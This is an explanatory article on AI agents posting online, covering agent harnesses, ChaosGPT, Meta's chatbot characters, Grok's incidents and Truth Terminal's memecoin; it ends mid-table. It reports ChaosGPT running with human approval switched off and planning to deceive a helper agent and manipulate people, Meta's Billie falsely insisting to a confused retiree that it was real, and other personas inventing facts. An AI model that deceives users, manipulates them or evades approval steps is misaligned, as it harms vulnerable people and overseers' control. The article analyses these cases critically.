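# Autonomous AI agents as participants in online discourse

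## What it takes for an AI agent to take part in online discussion

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, take in text and produce text. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model's output can trigger an action, such as publishing a post, sending an email or making a payment, and the software feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. Since 2023, people have connected agents to social media accounts, inboxes and crypto wallets. Some have gathered followings or raised money, some have written to journalists, and at least one has publicly attacked a stranger online.

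Human involvement varies widely between accounts. Sometimes a person reads every draft before it is posted, and sometimes the operator (the person or organisation that sets the agent up, pays for it and can switch it off) checks only afterwards, if at all. All of these arrangements are called "autonomous", so readers can tell little from the word about how much a person was involved in any one case.

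### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself cannot read a forum, post to it, or remember earlier discussions, so an agent needs other parts that provide these abilities. *Components of A Coding Agent* (Raschka) defines an agent as a loop that uses a model together with tools, memory and feedback from its environment. The software around the model, which Raschka calls a harness, manages what input the model gets, which tools it may use and what carries over from one step to the next.

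*What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) describes the loop that an AI agent runs, for readers who have only used a chatbot. The model outputs a command, and the computer runs it and pastes the result into the conversation as though the user had typed it. The model then produces another output, and the process repeats until an output marks the task as complete. An agent on a social network works the same way, using one command to fetch the latest posts and another to send a reply.

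OpenClaw is a program that people download to run an agent on their own machines. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides each run into stages that include intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution and persistence. Intake is whatever starts the run, either a message from the operator or, if nobody has written, a timer that OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. Context assembly matters most for what the agent posts, because the model's only access to the past is its context window, the text it can see as it writes. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the software builds this text afresh from a base prompt, a short list of skills, some standing files and any settings for that run. The model then either writes a reply or requests a tool. Persistence means saving information to disk for later runs.

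An agent's memory is a set of files that the software loads back in. An agent that insults somebody on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday unless the software saved a note and gave it to the model again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes this process more generally. The agent uses internal actions, reasoning and retrieval, to choose what to do, and each cycle ends when it either writes to its long-term memory or acts on the outside world, which is the only part that readers of a social media account see.

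One of the standing files usually describes who the agent is. In OpenClaw this file is called SOUL.md, and its template includes a note to the agent that each session begins fresh and that the files are its memory. The file can also be reused in another program. Nous Research, which makes a competing agent called Hermes, supplies a script that copies SOUL.md across and converts the old memory files. So the character that regular readers recognise is largely a few pages of text that somebody can move, copy or edit.

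A conversation also has no point at which it is finished, unlike most jobs that people give to agents. *Agents in the Large* (2026) calls software an "agent in the small" if its largest unit of work is one bounded task, even if it runs for hours and keeps long-term memory in service of that task. An agent that answers strangers week after week needs the timer and the saved files because its activity isn't organized around a single task.

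### One full cycle: ChaosGPT, April 2023

On 30 March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT (later spelled AutoGPT), a free program that ran OpenAI's models in such a loop. Six days later, an anonymous programmer uploaded a video of a modified copy called ChaosGPT.

*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the text that Auto-GPT sent to the model on each pass. A programmer reverse-engineered this prompt, then spent a night doing the software's job by hand, feeding results to GPT-4. The prompt began with a name, a role and an order to make every decision without the user's help. It then listed goals, a few constraints and twenty numbered commands, including ones to search Google, start a helper agent, send a tweet and do nothing. One constraint limited short-term memory to 4,000 words and advised saving anything important to a file. The model had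 to reply in a fixed format, with fields for its reasoning, plan and self-criticism, and a single command for the software to run.

A programmer tested an agent by asking it for a short story about flowers. The agent's plan ended with tweeting the story to the user, which nobody had requested, but tweeting was on its list of commands. An agent's decision to post publicly can look like ambition when it may only reflect the commands available to it.

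ChaosGPT's operator filled in the same kind of form with the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and the goals of destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos, manipulating people and attaining immortality, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. By default, Auto-GPT waited for approval after every action. According to its README, the operator could type "y" to approve one command, "y -N" to approve N commands, or "n" to quit. ChaosGPT ran in continuous mode, which removed this wait and which the developers advised against using. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* describes the moment in the video when a warning appeared and the operator typed "y". The press reports mention no other approval in the recorded run.

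Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes the cycle that followed. The model first wrote that it should find the most destructive weapons available and issued a Google search. The results included a news article on the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear device of 1961. With that text in its context, the model next produced a tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. AutoGPT's posting tool was a few lines of code that read four account keys from the operator's settings, logged in to Twitter and sent whatever text the model supplied, with no filter or review.

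Later in the same run, ChaosGPT started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 to research weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching Google.

A second video followed within about a week. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reports that the model's output ranked the five goals by what its resources allowed and chose manipulation, to be carried out on Twitter. Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* reproduces the plan, which was to analyse comments on earlier tweets, answer them, research manipulation techniques, and use social media to manipulate people's emotions. The self-criticism field adds that the methods should stay legal, to avoid "legal complications". Dupré jokes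 about this scruple, but Auto-GPT's stock prompt told every agent to pursue strategies "with no legal complications", so the model was probably repeating a line from Richards's template.

The account achieved very little. It had 19 followers when Vice first looked, about 2,600 at Vice's second report and about 10,000 by Harrison Dupré's count, and she guessed that most had come to watch. One tweet, which called human beings among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence, drew over 400 likes in a week, according to Know Your Meme. From 9 April the account tried to recruit internet personalities. It told one critic that humanity was doomed and promised another user a reward under its rule. These attempts had no chance of manipulating anyone because the account announced its intentions in public. Vice concluded that the program could search and tweet but could barely manipulate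 anybody.

The evidence is limited because the reporters worked from videos and tweets that the operator had chosen to publish. Without full logs, nobody can tell how many duller runs the operator discarded. It is also unclear which model the agent used. The Decoder reported GPT-3.5, but the Auto-GPT README describes GPT-4 as the main engine and GPT-3.5 as the model for summarising files.

### What the older bots could not do

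Automated accounts were common long before this, so access to Twitter was not new. Willison (2022), a software developer, wrote that April that he wanted a Twitter bot to post daily graphs of Covid levels in sewage, taken from a county web page. He had to obtain account credentials for it, much as ChaosGPT's operator did a year later.

An agent differs from a scheduled script in what happens between the timer and the post. Someone who writes a script like Willison's sets the source, time and format in advance, and only the data change, so they can describe nearly everything the bot will ever publish before switching it on. ChaosGPT's operator could not have predicted its tweet about the Tsar Bomba, which depended on what a search returned and how the model interpreted the results. A script that posts graphs also ignores replies, whereas ChaosGPT's second plan began with reading them. These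 differences roughly make ChaosGPT a participant, though a bad one, rather than a noticeboard.

### Five questions to ask of any account

How autonomous an agent was depends on who set its goal, who chose its words, who approved publication, who held the account and the money, and who could stop it. Two invented accounts show why these five questions need separate answers.

Suppose an amateur astronomer sets up two agents to discuss comets on a social network, with the same model, persona file and four-hour timer. One, CometDesk, has an approval step, so the software sends each draft to her phone and publishes only what she accepts. The other, CometNight, publishes its drafts immediately. At three in the morning, a stranger tells both accounts that a brightness figure in an earlier post is wrong. Both agents draft the same reply, defending the figure and accusing the stranger of holding a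 grudge.

CometDesk's draft waits until breakfast, when the astronomer checks the figure, finds that the stranger is right, and replaces the draft with a correction. By then, CometNight's accusation has been public for five hours, the stranger has replied, and CometNight has answered again.

| | Daily graph bot | ChaosGPT | CometDesk | CometNight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The programmer | The operator | The astronomer | The astronomer |
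| Who chose the words? | The programmer, apart from the data | The model | The model, subject to her edits | The model |
| Who approved publication? | The programmer, once, in writing the script | Nobody, after one "y" at the start | The astronomer, draft by draft | Nobody |
| Who held the account and the money? | The programmer | The operator | The astronomer | The astronomer |
| Who could stop it? | The programmer | The operator | The astronomer, before a post appears | The astronomer, after a post appears |

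The goal and account rows list a human in every column. CometNight is more independent than CometDesk in its wording and publishing, but not in its purpose. The last row is incomplete, because the platform can also close any of these accounts, and the company that supplies the model can cut off the operator's access. Auto-GPT, for example, would not run without a paid OpenAI account.

An approval step can also provide less oversight than it seems to. An Auto-GPT operator who typed "y -50" approved fifty commands without seeing them. Cohney observes that agents normally ask permission before running a command, that this is slow, and that many users turn it off, a setting the industry calls YOLO mode (for "you only live once"). If the astronomer starts accepting forty drafts a day without reading them, CometDesk becomes CometNight with no change in the software. If she instead publishes only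 the two funniest of every thirty drafts, she largely creates the character her audience follows by choosing what it posts, and readers could not tell this from the account.

OpenClaw's template contains a written request that the agent check before taking public actions nobody asked for. This is a weaker safeguard than a lock in the software. The model may ignore the request, but the lock holds whatever the model writes, so only the lock counts as an approval step.

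### Where an agent's goals come from

ChaosGPT's operator typed in its goals, but the model supplied the smaller aims, such as winning followers who like bombs. In accounts that run for longer, an agent's goals can come from at least four sources, and these sources can combine.

An operator's instruction is the plainest of them, and anyone with the prompt can check it.

A persona file is harder to interpret, because the agent may be able to rewrite it. OpenClaw's template says the agent may develop the file and asks it to tell the user about any change. After enough edits, an agent may be following instructions that no human wrote. But OpenClaw's documentation also offers operators a prompt that orders the agent to rewrite its persona file, SOUL.md, to add strong opinions and remove corporate-sounding rules. The agent then writes every word of the new file, but the operator has still chosen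 the character. Cohney suspects that humans directed the religion that agents appeared to found on Moltbook, a social network for agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. He infers this from how well structured the posts were and how far they spread. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the files themselves would be.

Platforms also influence how agents behave. If a site gives each agent a balance, charges it for every run and shuts it down at zero, agents there will tend to ask people for money, whatever their operators wrote. Votes and token prices can have a similar effect. Cohney saw profit incentives take over Moltbook within hours, though he attributes much of that to the people prompting the bots.

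Training also gives agents tendencies, which show up when nothing else explains their behaviour. Cohney reports that agents left running long enough drift towards cosmic themes and posts about consciousness. ChaosGPT's helper is a smaller example. Nothing in the experiment's goals called for a peaceful agent, so the helper's refusal most likely came from the model's training.

An operator can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the astronomer rewrites the comet agent's persona file and moves the agent to another site, but it keeps drifting into talk about the meaning of existence until she swaps the model, training is the likely cause. Outsiders can seldom run this test because they need the operator's files and cooperation.

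A person who claims that an agent has "goals of its own" could therefore mean any of the four, or some blend, and none of them requires the agent to be conscious. Philosophers have a fairly modest sense of "desire" that fits. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) sets out theories on which a stored representation counts as a desire, rather than a belief, because of its role in planning action. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes as its model the agents of Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, where the software stores beliefs and desires and calls on a language model to plan from them. By that standard, a line in SOUL.md that steers what an agent posts might qualify as a desire. Showing that an agent is conscious takes a further argument, which the 2024 paper builds on global workspace theory, the view that a state is conscious when the mind broadcasts it widely among its specialised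 processes. Accepting the account of desire while rejecting that argument leaves open whether an agent can mean what it posts.

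## AI accounts run by the platforms themselves, 2023 to 2026

ChaosGPT's operator needed an account from Twitter and a model from OpenAI, and either company could have ended the experiment. For some of the most widely seen AI accounts, the same people have controlled the operator, the model's supplier and the platform. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made AI characters that ran on its own models and had profiles on its own sites. On X, formerly Twitter, an account named Grok answers users with a model from xAI, and Elon Musk controls both xAI and X.

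### Meta's 28 characters

Meta announced its AI characters on 27 September 2023. Its *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lists fourteen celebrities who would play characters under other names. Tom Brady, the American football player, played a sports debater called Bru, and the model Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". Other characters, including Liv and a grandfather called Brian, were not played by celebrities. People in the United States could message the characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

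Meta controlled the characters' public posts more closely than their private replies. Meta (2023) stated that it managed the public profiles and their pictures, and that AI-generated images would carry a watermark and the hashtag #ImaginedWithAI. It did not say whether staff or a model wrote the captions. In direct messages, the AI's replies went straight to the user. The characters were chatbots with public profiles and were hardly agents, because they could not decide to post or start a conversation.

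Within a week, the characters' private replies were disparaging products and brands that the same celebrities promoted, Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Meta's AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D'Amelio and Tom Brady*. Meta compared the celebrities to actors playing a part, but Fortune (2023) reported that younger users might miss the distinction, citing the experience of Elizabeth Adams, a parent and child psychiatrist.

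The larger problem was lack of interest. Users had almost universally ignored the remaining profiles, which posted nothing after April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. In late July 2024 Meta took the celebrity characters offline. It had reportedly paid some of the stars as much as $5 million (Business Insider, *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year*, 2024). Meta moved its effort to AI Studio, which lets users build their own characters. Liv, Brian and a few others stayed up. They no longer posted, but users could still chat with them.

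### Liv and the deletions of January 2025

Connor Hayes, Meta's vice president of product for generative AI, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 27 December 2024 that he expected AI characters to exist on Meta's platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do", with bios, profile pictures and posts. Users had already made hundreds of thousands of characters with Meta's tools, though SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the vast majority were private.

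Hayes was describing a future product. Readers who looked for it found leftover profiles from 2023 and concluded that the rollout had begun. 404 Media pointed out the mistake at the time, but the claim that Meta launched Liv in 2025 has persisted.

Liv, an AI character on Instagram, had a bio that described it as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller", and its profile was labelled "AI managed by Meta". The columnist Karen Attiah published her exchange with it in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). When she asked who had made it, the chatbot answered that its team consisted of ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, and that the leader was a "Dr. Rachel Kim". It also agreed that its existence did harm and that Black creators ought to rebuild it.

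Liv's statement about its designers is poor evidence of who they were, although many people took it as a confession. A language model has information about who designed a character only if somebody put it in the training data or the prompt, and it would be unusual for an Instagram character's prompt to list the staff who made it. Liv also described its background differently to different users. It told Attiah that it had a Black father and a white mother of Irish and Polish descent, told other users that it was Ethiopian-Italian, and told the journalist Parker Molloy that it had grown up in an Italian American home.

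When Attiah asked about the discrepancy, the chatbot replied that Kim's team had given it tools for guessing a user's demographic group, and that the team treated white as the neutral identity. This would be serious if true, but Attiah could not check it. The discrepancy could also have a more mundane explanation. If the persona file contained little more than the bio, the model had to invent parents and ancestry in every new conversation, and it would have drawn on whatever the user's questions suggested, which in Attiah's case was race.

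Attiah warned readers not to take the chatbot's output as fact, but she also concluded from it that Meta had designed Liv to cater to white audiences. Her better argument is that Liv is "digital blackface", meaning that a company had used the speech and likeness of a Black woman to hold people's attention. Anyone could verify that from the profile, whether or not the chatbot's answers were true.

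Brian is an even clearer example of how unreliable these self-descriptions are. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, recounts a chat in which Brian claimed that its makers had interviewed 100 retirees through a New York nonprofit. The nonprofit did not exist. Brian also dated its Instagram debut to 2020, three years before Meta launched the characters. When Morrow asked about profit, it gave a speech on emotional manipulation. The speech was quotable because it matched what critics already believed about Meta, but the model had no access to the company's motives.

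Meta removed the profiles on Friday 3 January 2025. Its spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, said they were part of an early experiment and that Meta removed them because of a bug that stopped people from blocking them. Users had found the same problem. The Advocate also reported that many of the accounts following two of the profiles were AI accounts, and that the two followed each other.

### Big sis Billie and Meta's rules for chatbots

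In its 2024 clear-out of characters, Meta deleted Jenner's Billie but kept a variant, "Big sis Billie", on Facebook Messenger, with the same opening line and a picture of a different dark-haired woman. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), reports the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who began writing to the chatbot. He had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused.

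His first message was the single letter "T", and the whole transcript runs to about a thousand words. The chatbot's replies soon turned flirtatious, and it proposed meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was and sent him a New York address with a door code. On the evening of 25 March 2025, over his family's objections, he set off to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. The fall was an accident, but the transcript leaves little doubt that he was on his way to meet the chatbot.

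The chat showed him several signs that Billie was a machine. A line at the top warned that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath Billie's name, and beside the name was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to tell people that a profile is authentic. Someone already unsure could easily have given the check mark more weight than the letters, particularly after the chatbot insisted that it was real.

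Horwitz also obtained the internal rules that Meta's staff and contractors used when building and training its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Nothing in it barred a bot from claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting. *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, a companion Reuters story carried by Global News, reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The rules allowed bots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, make false medical claims, and write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

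Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the provisions that let bots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults, and it declined to provide the revised text.

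The document sets the outer limit of what a bot may write, with the caveat that permitted outputs are not necessarily ideal, so it does not by itself explain why Billie flirted. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas, and they routinely offered themselves as love interests and suggested meetings unprompted. Since several characters behaved alike, the cause was probably their shared training or instructions rather than Billie's own persona.

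Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's push for engagement. Two of his sources, both unnamed, said that in 2024 meetings Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on their account.

### Bots that write first

Billie could flirt with users, but only after they messaged it first. In 2025 Business Insider reported on training documents for "Project Omni" from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that worked with Meta. The project would let AI Studio characters send unprompted follow-ups that refer to earlier conversations. The stated purpose in the guidelines was to improve "re-engagement and user retention", according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing the follow-ups.

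The Decoder reported that a bot could write only to a user who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and only once if the user did not answer. This resembles a very restricted form of OpenClaw's heartbeat. The rule prevents bots from messaging strangers, but it offers less protection to a lonely person who has already begun to confide in a character and now gets a message from it in the same inbox as messages from friends.

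### Grok in public threads

Meta's characters talked mostly in private, where a bad reply reached one person, whereas Grok replies publicly on X under other people's posts. When a user tags Grok in a thread, the software gives the model the post and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the persecution of white people, in answer to unrelated questions. It did so when a baseball podcast asked about Gunnar Henderson's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Another user who wanted to confirm a pitcher's salary got a reply about farm murders and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them were deleted.

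xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted, and then issued a statement. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Gizmodo pointed out that this left open who had done it. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, and had attributed that one to a former OpenAI employee. This time, The Decoder reported, it restored the old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised stricter review of changes and a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

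Grok failed again less than two months later. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated its published instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later.

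xAI apologised at the end of that week. It attributed the posts to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. To find the fault, its engineers ran ablations, meaning that they took parts of the instructions out and compared the results. Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

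The mechanism is plausible because the post that Grok is answering sits in its context window, so an instruction to match the post's tone gives its author some control over the reply. A hateful post will tend to produce a hateful reply. xAI similarly described Grok as "susceptible" to existing posts, including extremist ones. But the instructions contain nothing about Hitler or Jewish surnames. According to Czopek's report, Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed as well, which makes xAI's clean separation between the code and the model hard to accept in full.

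The two failures differ in where the words came from. In May a person inserted a message and the model repeated it. In July, if xAI's account is right, the instructions mostly set a tone, and the model drew the content from its training and the threads. Publishing the prompt works well against the May kind of failure, because outsiders can spot a planted political line. It helps less with an instruction about tone, which looks harmless until someone tests it on an offensive thread.

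### When the owner also ranks the feed

An ordinary operator can write an agent's posts but can't ensure that people see them. Facebook and X run the ranking software that decides which posts and comments each person sees first, so they could give their own bots a larger audience than any outsider could get.

There is little evidence that either company has done so deliberately. One suggestive case is from a private Facebook group for parents in New York, where Meta AI, the company's general assistant, answered a question about school programmes by claiming to have a gifted and disabled child at a particular school. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* found that this was the top-ranked comment on the post. The article does not establish why, and the comment could have risen because it was strange enough for people to react to it. The failure of the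 28 characters suggests otherwise, since Meta could have filled feeds with them and either chose not to or tried without success.

The owner's other powers are easier to document. Meta gave its own chatbot a blue check mark. It also controlled the block button, which was broken when people wanted to block its AI profiles. Companies can delete their own bots' posts after an embarrassment, so much of what is known about Liv and about Grok's worst episodes survives in screenshots. When Grok praised Hitler, X had to moderate a product of its owner's other company, whereas it would have had no stake in an outside operator's bot.

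xAI wrote in its July apology that Grok was meant to give "helpful and truthful" answers, while Meta has talked more about enjoyment and company. When Meta launched its characters in 2023, it wanted talking to them to feel like talking to familiar people, and Hayes spoke of making the apps more entertaining. Zuckerberg argued in an April 2025 interview that most people have fewer friends than they would like. He thought that bots "probably" would not replace human relationships but would add to people's social lives once the stigma faded. He had told investors in October 2024 that much more AI-generated content was coming to the feeds (Hays, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*). In 2026 Meta bought Moltbook, the social network for agents.

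Some critics accept part of the case for companion chatbots. Wongbandue's widow, Linda, told Horwitz that a digital companion might help people her age with depression, but she objected to the romance. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, saw nothing inherently bad in people turning to a chatbot for advice without judgment. But social media companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer, and she thinks the surest way to keep them is to exploit the wish "to be seen, to be validated". She added that Meta placed the bots in the inboxes that people associate with friends. That October, a critic similarly warned in Fortune (2025) that tying AI chats to Meta's advertising business would strengthen the incentive to keep people talking.

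The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. Zuckerberg's argument about loneliness doesn't depend on bots claiming to be human, and Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, believes her father would probably have stayed at home if Billie had not written that it was real. Meta could keep its companions and forbid them to say they are real. If use then fell noticeably, Lee's suspicion about the business would look well founded, but only Meta has the figures.

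Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguishes a platform that lets a user post something troubling from one that produces the material itself. She considers the moral difference clear but thinks its legal consequences are not yet settled.

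## Truth Terminal and the GOAT memecoin, 2024

Truth Terminal is an account on X that posts crude jokes and musings written by a language model. Unlike Grok and Meta's characters, which companies owned, it is run by one person, Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. In October 2024, a stranger created a cryptocurrency token based on one of the account's running jokes. The account endorsed the token, its price soared, and the tokens in the account's own crypto wallet became worth more than a million dollars on paper.

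A widely shared X post, quoted by the Daily Dot, said that two AIs had created a meme and that a third AI had become obsessed with it and was "quickly becoming a millionaire", but the post left out several people involved.

### Two chatbots talking without end

In March 2024 Ayrey wrote a script that made two instances of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, the instructions invited the models to explore their dreams, assured them that they were in a safe environment, gave them CTRL+C as a "safeword" and promised that Ayrey would step in if the conversation became dangerous, though he never did. On 19 March he announced Infinite Backrooms, a website where such conversations ran continuously.

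Each model in the Backrooms mostly received the other's output, without the human messages that tend to pull an ordinary chat back to a task, so an odd theme could grow from one turn to the next. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Ayrey also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The post originally included the claim that he had retrained Claude on text from places like 4chan, an anonymous message board, but according to a correction at the end, he had only prompted it, partly with the help of other copies of Claude. The strange material therefore came from a commercial model under unusual prompting. This fits Cohney's later observation that agents drift towards cosmic themes when nobody interrupts them.

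One recurring theme was goatse, an obscene shock photograph from the early web, and the models built a mock religion around it. Ayrey picked out the conversations he found most interesting and wrote a paper about them with another instance of Claude. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the paper to 20 April 2024. The paper had a spoof affiliation, the "University of Unbridled Speculation", and its main case study was the "Goatse Gospel". The models invented the religion, but it reached the public because Ayrey chose it from a large amount of other output.

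### From the Backrooms to X

Ayrey then fine-tuned a second model, meaning he trained an existing model further on text he chose. He started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. The LessWrong reconstruction specifies Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first posts, so the version number is either a mistake or refers to a later upgrade.

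Descriptions of the training data also differ. The reconstruction lists the paper and about 500 Backrooms conversations. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) says that the data were Ayrey's own conversations with Claude. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey put the total at "maybe 500 megabytes" and said that the model was trained on a kind of corruption of his chat logs and began by talking the way he talks. All of these sources agree that the data came from conversations Ayrey had set up or taken part in.

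The account began posting on 17 June 2024. The model's prompt presented a simulated command line in which one command sent a tweet. The accompanying text included a warning that the model sometimes got stuck on one train of thought, and an instruction always to return to Twitter because the posting command was its "best friend". Like Auto-GPT's list of twenty commands, this made public posting the obvious next step whatever the model was writing about.

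For nearly three weeks the posts did not mention goatse. On 5 July the account said it was switching its main source of information to a 4chan board, and that night it first wrote about goats. Three days later, after a user's question included the words "deep shitposts", it mentioned goatse, and it kept doing so. The reconstruction calls this a "sleeper agent", a term for a model that behaves normally until a trigger brings out hidden behaviour. The evidence for this is thin because it consists of one sequence of posts. Researchers who study sleeper agents usually train the trigger in deliberately and then test the model with and without it. A simpler explanation is that the training text contained many references to goatse, and a prompt about related subjects made the model more likely to mention it. Once the account had posted about goatse, those posts could lead to further mentions because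 they were in the model's context window.

### Andreessen's $50,000

In early July Ayrey posted an image of what Truth Terminal had said it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tweeted that the bot should be freed. The two then negotiated in public.

Squiffs reproduces the request in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. The bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 for security in case it got "locked up" or could no longer earn money. It also proposed a token that only people who had engaged enough with the bot could buy. Andreessen agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. Blockworks dates the exchange to 8 and 9 July, while International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* places it on a Wednesday, which would be 10 July.

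The money went to Ayrey's crypto wallet, according to the LessWrong reconstruction. International Business Times calls it the bot's wallet, but also reports that Conor Grogan of the crypto exchange Coinbase offered to help the bot generate a secure one, which the bot could not do by itself.

Andreessen approached first, in response to something Ayrey had posted. Blockworks guesses that Ayrey nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of people were by then trying to get its attention. He may have, but the nudge isn't needed to explain the contact. The grant also greatly increased the account's reach. The Information says that it had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen followed it, and by late October it had 113,000.

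### The night of 10 October

A memecoin is a crypto token whose price depends on attention to a joke rather than on earnings. By autumn, several people had reason to expect one about Truth Terminal. The bot had pitched a token in July, and Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled plans to do something similar in August. Lazar also describes swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and promote coins based on them. One such coin, for another AI account called Fi, had already failed to take off.

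According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Truth Terminal tweeted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus, at 10:11 p.m. on 10 October. At 11:17 a crypto enthusiast told it about a new token with nearly the same name and the ticker GOAT. At 1:16 the next morning, Ayrey publicly asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy any. At 1:28 the bot confirmed its endorsement.

In its endorsement, the bot called GOAT a funny meme that had people excited, and added that "your memes don't own you". Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought the token coaxed the bot into discussing it. But The Information says the bot hyped the coin without prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls the endorsement "apparently independent". The reconstruction is more convincing because it links individual tweets and their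 times. Ayrey's question twelve minutes earlier was a prompt, even if he had no particular answer in mind.

Nobody had identified the token's creator when Lazar wrote two weeks later. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) say in *Truth Terminal* that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, which eventually led an anonymous developer to create GOAT. This gives the bot a lot of credit, since it had talked about a token but the developer made one on different terms, without the engagement test the bot had proposed.

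GOAT launched at a market capitalisation (the last traded price times the number of tokens) of about $4,000, which had reached $19 million when Squiffs wrote. The post quoted by the Daily Dot put it at $150 million within days, and *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) says it passed $500 million in just over a week. By 25 October it had peaked at almost $900 million, and the LessWrong reconstruction later put it above $1 billion.

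### How the launch curve sets a price

The stranger used pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain without giving a name. People trade a new token there with a program rather than with each other. The program holds the tokens, and sells them and buys them back at prices set by one formula. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) points out that someone can therefore always sell, but that the proceeds cannot exceed the SOL, Solana's currency, that buyers have paid in.

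The formula is called a constant-product curve because the program tracks an amount of SOL and an amount of tokens, and every trade must leave their product unchanged. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) gives the starting values as 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens, so the product is 32.19 billion. Both amounts are partly notional, since nobody deposits the first 30 SOL, which only set the starting price, and only 793.1 million of the tokens are for sale on the curve.

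If a buyer spends 10 SOL on a new token, the SOL number rises from 30 to 40. To keep the product at 32.19 billion, the token number must fall to 804.75 million, so the buyer receives the difference, about 268 million tokens. The price at any moment is the SOL number divided by the token number. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) shows that this equals the square of the SOL number divided by the constant product. The purchase therefore multiplies the price by (40/30)², or about 1.78, a rise of 78% before fees.

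A pump.fun token has a total supply of one billion, which gives these values along the curve:

| | SOL number | Token number | Market capitalisation | SOL actually paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30 | 1,073 million | 28 SOL | 0 |
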